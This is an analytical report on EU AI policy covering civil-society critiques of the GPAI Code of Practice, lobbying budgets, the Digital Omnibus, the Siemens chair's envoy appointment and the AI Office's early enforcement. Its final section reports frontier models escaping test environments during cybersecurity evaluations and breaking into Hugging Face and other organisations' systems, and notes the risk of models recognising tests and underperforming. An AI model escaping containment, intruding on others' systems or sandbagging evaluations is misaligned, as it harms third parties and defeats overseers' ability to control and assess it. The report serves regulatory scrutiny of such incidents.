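Critics answered the drafters' reasons one by one in an open letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025).

The chairs had said they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. A Code based on these frameworks would therefore have the same gaps.

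Another argument was that harm to rights arises mainly when someone builds a model into a product, so the product's maker should deal with that harm. This is partly true, since a recruitment tool can discriminate in ways that depend on how an employer uses it. But usually only the model's developer can inspect the training data. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues pointed out that outsiders found child abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset only because it was open.

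The legal argument was the most important. The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The drafters seem to have concluded that discrimination did not qualify, because a small, old model can discriminate too. The critics replied that the same definition mentions fundamental rights and refers to a model's reach as well as its effects. CDT added that the Act's preamble recognises bias and harm to privacy among the risks that international approaches have identified.

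The wording partly supports the drafters, because reach appears in the part of the definition about the size of the impact, and a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. That is a reason to check each rights risk against the definition, but it does not justify making the whole category optional when lawmakers named fundamental rights in the text. Some forms of discrimination may also change as models improve. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cite research in which advanced models still discriminated, but covertly.

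They also used R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to show what the third draft could have allowed. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk partly because it has very many users, even if its training fell below the computing threshold. Under the draft, DeepSeek could have signed the Code after such a designation and still ignored bias and disinformation, two of the risks that grow with the number of users.

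### What the final text did

The final Code keeps four compulsory risks, and discrimination is not one of them. But Samwald and colleagues removed the word "optional" from its treatment of other risks. A company must list possible risks under five headings, including fundamental rights. The examples it has to draw on include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power.

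The company then checks whether each risk meets the legal definition of systemic risk. If it does, the company must analyse it by the same procedure as a weapons risk, and outside evaluators may have to test for it. These duties don't apply to risks that the company decides are outside the definition. The company must consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Scientific Panel, so either body could make a rights risk harder to dismiss.

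Rights groups therefore regained a requirement that companies consider these risks, but not a guarantee that companies would assess them. Companies must always assess the four named systemic risks but not the others, so Torchio and Goodger are too generous when they write that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. CSET, an American research centre, describes the two levels correctly. The human-rights organisation WITNESS was disappointed, concluding in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that private-sector interests had prevailed over civil society's requests on fundamental rights.

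Critics mostly blamed the companies for the ranking. *Civil society's urgent warning* expressed concern that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues described a workshop at which a participant defended lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. Pressure from companies may explain why the list became shorter. Some of the chairs were safety researchers, and their expertise may explain which risks stayed on the list, since the four that remain are ones their field studies.

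### Who signed together

The open letter is also the clearest evidence of cooperation between the camps. Its signatories included these organisations:

- **Digital and human rights:** CDT Europe, ARTICLE 19, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation
- **Frontier AI:** The Future Society and Pour Demain
- **Others:** the Ada Lovelace Institute, the campaign group Avaaz and the European Writers' Council

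EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and BEUC did not sign, and neither did the Future of Life Institute. This does not prove that they disagreed. BEUC, for instance, sent its own comments, *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), in which it thanked the chairs for their openness and for a workshop with civil society.

The alliance was possible because the letter made a narrow request that groups could support whatever they thought of longtermism. The signatories asked the Commission to restore risks to fundamental rights and children, and did not ask it to remove loss of control or weapons. They acknowledged that they were all pursuing other arguments about the Code.

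The Future of Life Institute cooperated less visibly. Torchio and Goodger thank experts from the institute and from Pour Demain for contributing to the European Policy Centre's brief, though neither organisation necessarily endorsed every recommendation. The brief's recommendations combine the two camps' concerns. It recommends that the next version of the Code cover discrimination better, and that companies send interim risk reports to the AI Office before they release a model. It also recommends whistleblower protections and more technical staff at the Office.

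Both kinds of group also want independent testing. WITNESS and other groups listed the third draft's retreat from outside evaluation by default as one of their three main complaints, and safety researchers also wanted outside evaluation to be the default. An outside evaluator can test a model for racial bias and for whether it would help with a cyberattack, provided the company gives access and the contract covers both.

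The two camps now also meet through the AI Act's advisory bodies. Lázaro Cabrera, who co-wrote the article against the third draft, co-chairs the Advisory Forum, which has begun talks with the Scientific Panel's leaders about working together. They will have to deal with which risks to examine first, a question the joint letter could leave open. Campaigners can ask for more risks to be listed without dropping any, but a safety unit of about 40 people has to prioritize.

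## How does industry lobbying compare in size with safety advocacy?

Critics blamed the Code's short list of compulsory risks on pressure from companies, which have far more money for lobbying than either camp of campaigners. The digital industry declares spending about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU. The Centre for Future Generations and The Future Society, two of the best-known safety organisations in the debate, had a combined budget of about €9 million for all their work, including work on subjects other than AI. Companies also meet senior officials much more often.

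But lobbying budgets predict results poorly. Meta declares a larger budget than any other company, yet it refused to sign the Code and thought the Digital Omnibus did far too little. Siemens, which declares about a third as much, reportedly helped win a rollback of the AI Act.

### What organisations have to declare

The Commission, the Parliament and the Council run the Transparency Register under an agreement in force since July 2021. The agreement describes the register as mandatory, but no law obliges anyone to join. The register's *Guidelines* explain that the institutions instead withhold some kinds of access from organisations that don't register. Commissioners and their cabinets, or private offices, meet only registered organisations. Lobbyists must also be registered to apply for a long-term pass to the Parliament or to speak at its committee hearings.

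The definition of lobbying includes position papers, open letters, campaigns and research, if their purpose is to influence EU policy. A think tank's report on the AI Office can therefore count even if nobody from the think tank meets an official.

Each organisation lists the laws and policies it is trying to influence and states how many people do this work and how much of their time they spend on it. The register converts these figures into full-time equivalents (FTE). For example, three employees who spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week on lobbying count as 1.75 FTE. The count must include anyone with a pass to the Parliament.

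The financial information depends on the type of organisation:

| Type | What it declares |
|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | The estimated yearly cost of their EU lobbying, as a range |
| Consultancies and law firms that lobby for clients | Their clients, and the revenue from each as a range |
| Non-commercial groups, such as NGOs and think tanks | Their entire yearly budget, and their largest donors |

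This makes the money figures impossible to compare directly. Meta's figure excludes nearly everything the company does, while The Future Society's covers all its work, in every country. Non-commercial groups have been unable to declare a separate lobbying budget since September 2021, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by LobbyControl, a German campaign group, and Corporate Europe Observatory, a similar organisation in Brussels. Both campaign groups want everyone to declare a lobbying budget.

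Non-commercial groups must reveal more about who funds them. They have to name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget, which is why The Future Society's main donors are public.

### What stays off the register

The EU's lobbying rules exempt experts who answer a direct request from an EU institution for facts or advice, and contractors who report on work the Commission has paid for. METR can therefore advise the AI Office under its contract without declaring that work, and a safety researcher can answer a question from an official who phones without declaring it either.

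On the industry side, the largest gap in the register is probably lobbying by foreign governments, whose own officials and embassies do not have to register. If a company persuades Washington to put pressure on Brussels, the register does not cover the conversation between the two governments. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said in February 2025 that the company would seek President Trump's help whenever it felt EU rules discriminated against it, according to LobbyControl. In March 2026 von der Leyen stepped in to postpone a €1 billion fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.

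The Commission's register lists meetings with commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general within 14 days of their taking place. According to the European Commission's *Transparency register* page, all staff in management posts must also publish their meetings, with minutes. This rule covers the head of the AI Office's safety unit but not the researchers who work for him, so a company engineer or a think-tank analyst could meet one of those researchers without leaving a public record.

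### Who checks the entries

Officials from the three institutions form a secretariat, which screens new applications, monitors existing entries and investigates complaints. A management board of the institutions' secretaries-general oversees it, and both bodies decide by consensus, according to a presentation by the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025). The secretariat can remove an organisation that breaks the code of conduct and bar it from registering again for up to two years, but cannot impose fines.

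Some entries are plainly wrong. The European Biogas Association declared a lobbying budget of less than €100,000 for 2024, but also declared 12 full-time equivalent lobbyists and €156,000 in payments to outside firms. LobbyControl found that the entry was still uncorrected in May 2026.

The two campaign groups' 2025 complaint to the secretariat led to corrections worth about €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million was money that companies had failed to declare. The rest came from entries that registrants reduced or that disappeared from the register. The groups treat under-reporting as the main problem, and the errors left in their figures may indeed be mostly under-declarations, because large over-declarations are easier to spot and the groups now remove implausibly high entries before adding up their totals.

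The rules also inflate totals that add companies and trade associations together, because some money is counted twice. A company includes part of its association fees in its lobbying costs, and the association may then declare the same money when it spends it. The register allows this double counting to avoid underestimating lobbying costs.

### Staff and meetings

Staff and meetings are a fairer basis for comparison than money, because the rules for declaring them are the same for everyone. The Future Society declared the equivalent of two full-time lobbying staff in 2024. Danone, the food company, declares at least 2.5, and the Italian arms manufacturer Leonardo declares seven, according to LobbyControl. A company with no special interest in AI rules can therefore have more registered lobbying staff than one of the main safety organisations.

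Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that technology companies have been adding lobbyists. The Centre for Future Generations has an AI team of eight, but this is not a full-time-equivalent figure like those in the register, because the team also does research that may not be aimed at EU policy.

The difference in meetings is much wider. BusinessEurope, the main employers' association, has had about 600 high-level meetings with the Commission since 2014, or roughly one a week, more than any other lobby group. The Future Society's entry listed seven in six years, or about one a year. BusinessEurope lobbies on every subject from tax to chemicals, so only some of its meetings can have concerned AI, but even a tenth would be about five a year.

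Large technology companies averaged three lobbying meetings a day in the first half of 2025, and AI was the most common subject of tech lobbying, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), which summarises a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. According to Table.Media figures quoted by the same two groups, companies accounted for 40% of all meetings with commissioners' cabinets in 2025, business associations for 29% and NGOs for 16%, down from 22% under von der Leyen's first Commission.

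Part of this gap arises because business has more organisations in Brussels than NGOs do. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) reports that business makes up 47% of the register's 17,269 organisations and NGOs 27%. Business still has a larger share of the meetings than of the register, while NGOs have a smaller one. Some of that may be because companies ask for more meetings, but the register records only those that took place.

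### The money

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The ten biggest spenders accounted for €49 million, or about a third, Euronews reported.

The smaller and newer total, €73 million, covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that each declared at least €1 million as of 11 May 2026. The two groups took all 189 businesses in the register that declared that much and removed 16 whose figures seemed too high to be true. They also left out lobbying consultancies and law firms, because counting their income would count their clients' spending twice. Technology is the biggest-spending sector in the study, ahead of finance at €66.75 million.

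Both groups campaign against corporate influence. They want a legally binding register, an end to privileged access for industry, and "firewalls" that would keep technology lobbyists away from decisions on digital rights. Their campaigning affects how they interpret the figures more than the figures themselves, which come from the companies. Removing the 16 high entries also lowered their headline total.

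The table compares some of the largest business budgets with those of the two safety organisations. The company figures cover only lobbying, while the safety organisations' figures, in the last two rows, cover all their activities.

| Organisation | Amount | Covers | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €10 million or more | EU lobbying | Register, May 2026 |
| Amazon | €9 million | EU lobbying | Register, May 2026 |
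| Apple | €8 million | EU lobbying | Register, May 2026 |
| Microsoft | €7 million | EU lobbying | Register, May 2026 |
| BusinessEurope | At least €6 million | EU lobbying | Register, May 2026 |
| Siemens | At least €3.5 million | EU lobbying | June 2026 |
| Centre for Future Generations | €7.28 million | All activities | 2025 accounts |
| The Future Society | €2 million | All activities | 2023 accounts |

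Meta alone declares more for EU lobbying than the two safety organisations spend on all their work. Its lobbying budget has more than doubled since 2020, and Amazon's has grown about fivefold, from €1.75 million. The register's figures are always slightly old because each organisation reports its last completed financial year and updates its entry on its own date.

A precise ratio between industry and safety lobbying would be misleading. A company declares one sum for all its EU lobbying, which may also cover data protection, app stores or permits for data centres, so outsiders can't work out how much it spends on AI. The safety figures also leave out the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, and digital-rights and consumer groups often argue for strict rules as well. Even if only a tenth of the €151 million concerned AI, that would be about €15 million, well above the combined budgets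 of the two think tanks.

### Did the companies get the Code they wanted?

Model companies had their own workshops with the chairs and won some changes to the drafts. They won concessions on external evaluation in December 2024, but by July 2025 they had lost much of what they had gained.

Meta had the largest lobbying budget of all but disliked the final Code enough to reject it, which suggests that budgets did not determine the text.

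The companies had bargaining power that did not depend on their spending, because the Code is voluntary. The Commission wanted the frontier developers to sign, and any of them could threaten not to, however many lobbyists it employed in Brussels. Money may still have helped companies prepare detailed comments on three drafts in eight months.

Lobbying figures also leave out an advantage that the safety field had. Most of the people who led the systemic-risk groups came from that field, and they were writing the text rather than commenting on it. The register does not cover this kind of influence, because an organisation declares the staff it uses to lobby, not former colleagues whom the AI Office has appointed to draft the rules.

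### The Digital Omnibus

Industry did better with the Digital Omnibus. The political climate had shifted in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, named the AI Act and data protection law as targets for deregulation in his report on Europe's competitiveness. Less than two weeks later, Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI". The letter was presented as the voice of European business, but according to LobbyControl, at least a third of its supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or were close partners.

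SOMO, a Dutch centre that researches multinational companies, argues in *Innovation or irrelevance* that large technology firms shaped how Europe saw its choices. SOMO says their main achievement was to make regulation look like the reason Europe was falling behind, which helped them on every digital law at once.

At the end of October 2025, the Commission was still saying it did not plan to "stop the clock" on the AI rules, Euronews reported. Within weeks it proposed the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules. It prepared the package partly through five "reality check" workshops. LobbyControl found that 114 of the 138 attendees were companies and nine were civil society organisations. By contrast, the Code's drafters allowed any qualified organisation into the main forum, though companies also had separate meetings.

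Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also compared the proposal with lobbying papers and concluded that it closely followed the demands of large technology companies and their associations. This is weaker evidence than the attendance figures, because officials may have copied the lobbying papers or both may have responded to the same problem. The technical standards were late, for instance, and companies would have asked for more time in any case.

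Missing standards can justify a delay, but they don't explain why lawmakers moved machinery largely out of the AI Act for good. The evidence of lobbying is more specific for this change. Siemens, the German engineering group, helped secure a rollback of the AI rules in spring 2026, Haeck (2026) reported in Politico's *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*. That rollback was probably the change for machinery, which is close to Siemens' main business. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the original Act, also said Siemens had lobbied to soften it, according to Padova News' *Hagemann Snabe's Influence on EU Policy*.

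Siemens declares lobbying spending of at least €3.5 million a year, according to The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest* (2026). Meta spends about three times as much, but it told the Irish government, which was preparing to take over the Council's presidency, that the Omnibus "falls significantly short". It wanted a pause in the whole series of digital laws and a complete overhaul of the rules. Meta was asking for far more than Siemens, so its disappointment does not prove that it lobbied less effectively. But national governments can more easily support a large European manufacturer with a narrow request than an American platform that wants to overhaul the rules.

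### Why the general-purpose rules kept their date

The rules for general-purpose models kept their timetable in the same negotiations, although the companies they affect are among the richest in the world. Several differences between the two sets of rules could explain this.

The simplest explanation for postponing the high-risk rules but not the model rules is timing. The model rules had applied since August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, although enforcement had not begun. The high-risk rules did not yet apply. Lawmakers can more easily postpone a duty that nobody has had to meet than suspend one that companies are already supposed to be meeting.

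Model companies also lacked the main argument for delay. Makers of high-risk systems could say they were still waiting for standards, but model companies had the Code, and most of the leading developers had signed it. A signatory that asked for a postponement would have had to explain why it couldn't yet do what it had promised. The Commission enforces the model rules itself, so it did not need to wait for 27 governments to set up authorities.

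Another difference is that high-risk rules affect banks, employers, hospitals and manufacturers all over Europe, and each of them can complain to a national government. The strictest model rules affect a small number of companies, most of them American, so delaying those rules would have done little for the European firms that the Omnibus was supposed to help.

Safety organisations also argued for keeping the model rules, and their work may have made it harder to add a delay during the negotiations. But the other explanations are enough to explain the outcome without their influence. A better test of that influence would be a proposal to weaken the model rules that had strong government support and that safety groups helped defeat.

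### Siemens' chair becomes an envoy

On 3 June 2026, less than a month after negotiators agreed on the Omnibus, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens and a former head of the software company SAP, as its first special envoy for industrial AI. He advises von der Leyen and Virkkunen on how to increase the use of AI in European industry. The European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* describes an unpaid post that runs until 31 March 2027 and includes writing a report. His brief covers all of industrial AI, with a focus on data centres, high-performance computing and chip supply.

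Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP who worked on the AI file for the Greens, told Haeck that her first reaction was "just: Wow". *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that forty-one centre-left MEPs asked the Commission about a possible conflict of interest.

Four civil society groups (The Good Lobby, Transparency International EU, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl) went further and wrote to the Commission on 10 June, asking it to revoke the appointment. The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026) cites the Commission's own rules, which require each commissioner to make sure that a special adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the job. It also cites Article 11 of the Staff Regulations, on the independence of EU staff.

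Their main objections concerned three positions listed in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a large stake in the AI market. He also sits on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies data centres with on-site power, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory added that Snabe owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

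His seat on Bloom Energy's board overlaps most directly with his work for the Commission, because data centres are a stated focus of that work. If his report recommends building more of them, Bloom could gain customers. The problem with Siemens is broader, since almost any policy on industrial AI affects the company.

The Commission responded that it had assessed Snabe's interests before appointing him and put "robust safeguards" in place. He agreed to suspend his role on several boards during his term, including those of Google Cloud and the AI software company C3.ai, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place* (2026). Further safeguards are meant to limit conflicts of interest when he returns to industry. The Commission also argued that his expertise was "not immediately available" among its own staff.

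These measures deal with part of the problem. Suspending the Google Cloud role matters because Google makes general-purpose models that the AI Office supervises. But in September Snabe was still chair of Siemens, whose lobbying had caused the dispute. The Scientific Panel's ban on ties to AI providers is much stricter. The Commission could reply that the panel judges companies, while an envoy for industry is supposed to know industry from the inside. That is a better reason to consult a company's chair than to give him an official title and a report to write.

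The groups then turned to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration. She opened an inquiry on 10 September. According to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026), the inquiry at that stage concerned the Commission's failure to answer the June letter, not the conflict itself.

Case 73718 concerns whether the Commission followed the Staff Regulations and its rules on special advisers when it chose Snabe, according to the European Ombudsman's case page, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (12 November 2026). The Ombudsman files the case under conflicts of interest and failure to be proactively transparent. She can criticise the Commission and recommend a remedy, but she cannot cancel an appointment.

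### What companies know that regulators don't

The Commission chose Snabe for the same reason that industry usually gives to defend its lobbying, which is that companies have knowledge the authorities lack. This is partly true of frontier AI. Developers know how they trained their models, what their own tests found and which safeguards slow a product down. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people to supervise all the developers, and it cannot write workable rules without asking them.

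The dispute over external evaluation shows how a regulator can use such knowledge without taking it on trust. Companies told the chairs that there were too few qualified evaluators. They were well placed to know this, but they also had an interest in saying it. The final Code accepts this reason only from a company that can show it searched and found none.

This is an argument against the strictest remedy that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl propose, a firewall modelled on the EU's existing limits on contact with tobacco companies. Officials can establish that smoking is harmful without a cigarette maker's help, but they need an AI developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model properly. More balanced workshops and published minutes would reduce the companies' advantage without cutting off the information they provide.

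Companies do not always lobby against safety rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, because it found the rules on catastrophic risk easier to accept than those on transparency and copyright.

Self-interest may explain some of this support. The leading developers already had safety frameworks like the one the Code requires, so they had less to change than a newcomer would. Signatories can also expect lighter treatment from the Commission. A company that backs a rule for these reasons is still bound by it, but it may resist when the AI Office asks for something its existing framework does not contain.

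## What has the AI Office done with its expertise since enforcement began?

The AI Office has used its new powers mainly to demand that companies share information regulators lack. Between August and early December 2026 it sent formal requests to more than 30 AI companies, then put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By 6 December it had not opened a formal case against either company.

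| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 31 July | Anthropic discloses break-ins at three organisations |
| 2 August | The Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| 10 August | Procedural rules for evaluations and fines take effect |
| 24 August | The Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 18 September | Google discloses a similar incident |
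| Mid-October | Press reports reveal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations may open within weeks |

### The requests of 24 August

Just before enforcement began, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office was likely to begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security, and it did. The requests went out three weeks after the powers took effect, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, thought the title made them sound less serious than they were. Companies whose models carry systemic risk also had to answer questions about their additional duties under Article 55 of the AI Act.

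*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the requests covered how companies protect their models against security threats, allow independent outside testing, and monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, later explained that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission separately approached providers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

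The Commission did not name the recipients, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that there were more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia. At least nine of them had not signed any part of the Code of Practice, since only 22 companies had. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether the first round included all the leading developers.

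The formal requests marked a change of method. Mätzler found the Office very cooperative during the year before enforcement. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office relied on technical compliance dialogues and expected them to continue and intensify after August. A company that gives misleading answers to a formal request now risks a fine.

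The Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on GPAI models. These could matter as much as the requests, because they can bring in information that a model company would rather not disclose.

### What it takes to judge the answers

A lawyer can check whether a company has a policy on outside testing, but only someone who has tested models can tell whether the tests could have found anything. If a company said that an independent evaluator had spent four weeks on its model and found no dangerous abilities, the Office would need to know whether the evaluator had a version without safeguards, how hard the evaluator tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the model could have recognised the test and underperformed.

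Answers about security are even harder to assess. A company that says its models cannot leave their test environment is making a claim about every connection between that environment and the outside world, including those through third-party software. A specialist would ask who had tried to break the environment, how capable a model they had used, and whether anyone would have noticed an escape. The safety unit's strength in cybersecurity should help here.

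Monitoring is partly a statistical problem. A company that reports few cases of misuse may have few, or its detection may be poor. One way to find out is to plant known examples and count how many the system misses.

The Office can compare more than 30 sets of answers, which none of the companies it questioned can do. That should help it decide whether a company's methods are "state of the art", as the Code requires, or merely convenient for the company. But a safety unit of about 40 people has to read all the answers, and the answers contain only what each company was willing to put in writing.

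### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hardest case began in July 2026, before the Office had any powers. Two OpenAI models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, and the other was unreleased. OpenAI also informed the AI Office. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity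 test.

All these incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. According to Uuk, the New York Times concluded on 27 September that it was unclear how enforcement applied to the Hugging Face breach.

### Does the exemption for testing apply?

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market". On that view, the Act begins to apply when a company offers a model to others, and a laboratory accident falls under other laws, even if it harms people outside. This reading also has a practical argument in its favour, because researchers need room to test dangerous abilities, and a company that feared a fine for every failed experiment might run fewer experiments.

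The Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large training run that creates it. The strongest support for this is in Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the duty did not apply before release, the reference to development would seem to add little. A company could answer that the reference means risks created during development that only appear later, such as those caused by a flaw in the training data.

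The exemption protects testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's unreleased model meets that condition, but Sol does not if it was already on sale in the EU. OpenAI could still argue that it was testing a modified version of Sol or developing a new product from it.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception probably does not help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as something done on purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data about an AI system. OpenAI planned only an internal test, even though the models left it and reached Hugging Face's systems.

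The most promising approach may be to focus on what the companies did beforehand. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg article in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then have to show that a company should have foreseen the danger and took too few precautions, but not that the test itself was illegal.

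Gori made a related point about the EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for harm from defective products. Under the directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori said that with AI, regulators may need to ask whether "I didn't want this to happen" is enough, or look at what the provider did to prevent it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Code of Practice, which requires them to secure unreleased models and to treat the models themselves as possible insider threats. This commitment would make it awkward for them to argue that internal tests are outside the Office's authority. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and a court would decide the case on the wording of the Act.

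On balance, the Commission has a good argument that the duty to assess risks begins before release. Its case on remedies is weaker. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but a company cannot withdraw a model it has never released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab told Soares that even with a released model, a provider can say it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. Pandit wanted regulators to clarify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has solved the problem.

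The companies disclosed the first break-ins in July, when their duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. They might also argue, therefore, that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct from that period. It could avoid much of this dispute if it found that the same weaknesses continued after 2 August.

### The duty to report

A company's failure to report an incident may be easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

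The clearest known lapse is an earlier failure to report. In May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. Soares wrote that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. If the Commission keeps to that position, it has a possible breach that does not depend on judging the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, although the timing problem would arise here too.

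The reporting duty also has gaps. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but future incidents may not be. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act's definition of a serious incident covers the harms on the Code's reporting list except serious cybersecurity breaches.

A model could get into a company's servers, look around and leave without causing any of those harms. That would still be an important warning for safety researchers, because it would show that the model could escape and nobody stopped it. Signatories of the Code have agreed to report serious breaches of this kind, but other companies have not.

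### From questions to a possible investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents about the summer's incidents. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reported, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Scientific Panel contributed to the questions, which covered the incidents, their effects in the EU and the companies' response.

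Euronews described this as an investigation, but the Commission uses the word more narrowly. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The reports about possible proceedings do not name Google, although its incident was similar. This may be because Google disclosed its incident later.

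Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. The rules that took effect on 10 August give a company access to the Commission's file and let it respond in writing to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They also set out how a company must give technical access to a model and how the Commission selects independent experts. An evaluation under these rules would require much more of the Office's expertise than a questionnaire does.

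### The critics and the Commission's reply

In autumn 2026, after the hacking incidents, the MEP Axel Voss said the Commission's enforcement was too weak and its working methods did not suit a technology that changes so fast. He also complained that it had neglected the question of who is liable for harm caused by AI. Voss belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so party rivalry does not explain his criticism.

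In an article based on more than 20 interviews, The New York Times reported that the Act had gone from a blueprint for other countries to a cautionary tale. It attributed this to fears about competitiveness, the delay to the high-risk rules, and a shortage of staff and money. Von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because other countries might not follow and Europe could suffer economically and politically. The delay to the high-risk rules did not affect the AI Office's work on frontier models, so it is a poor measure of that work.

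In September, Risto Uuk, who summarised both criticisms in his newsletter, called the first requests "a necessary first step" but said that requests alone could not enforce the Act. The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA went further in an open letter to EU leaders in November. According to Uuk, they asked the Commission to follow up its questions with every available measure, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies say about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

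That last request is more useful, because the Commission will need a way to verify the answers whatever it decides. Nobody outside the Commission can tell whether a fine would be justified until it has assessed those answers.

The Commission replies that the law is adequate and the Office is applying it. In September a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, in response to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up. But von der Leyen had just promised to bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, which suggests that she saw a need for more than the existing rules.

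The European Commission also says, in its account of its powers, that the compliance dialogues have improved how companies assess and reduce systemic risks. That may well be true, but the talks are confidential, so outsiders can't easily confirm it.

### Staff, legal powers or political will?

The MEP Brando Benifei told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. The record so far supports parts of this, though the obstacle has changed over time.

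The Office had no legal power to compel answers from companies until 2 August, so it could not make OpenAI answer questions about Hugging Face in July, however many engineers it employed. It sent its first requests 22 days after that, which is fairly quick for a new regulator with more than 30 companies to write to.

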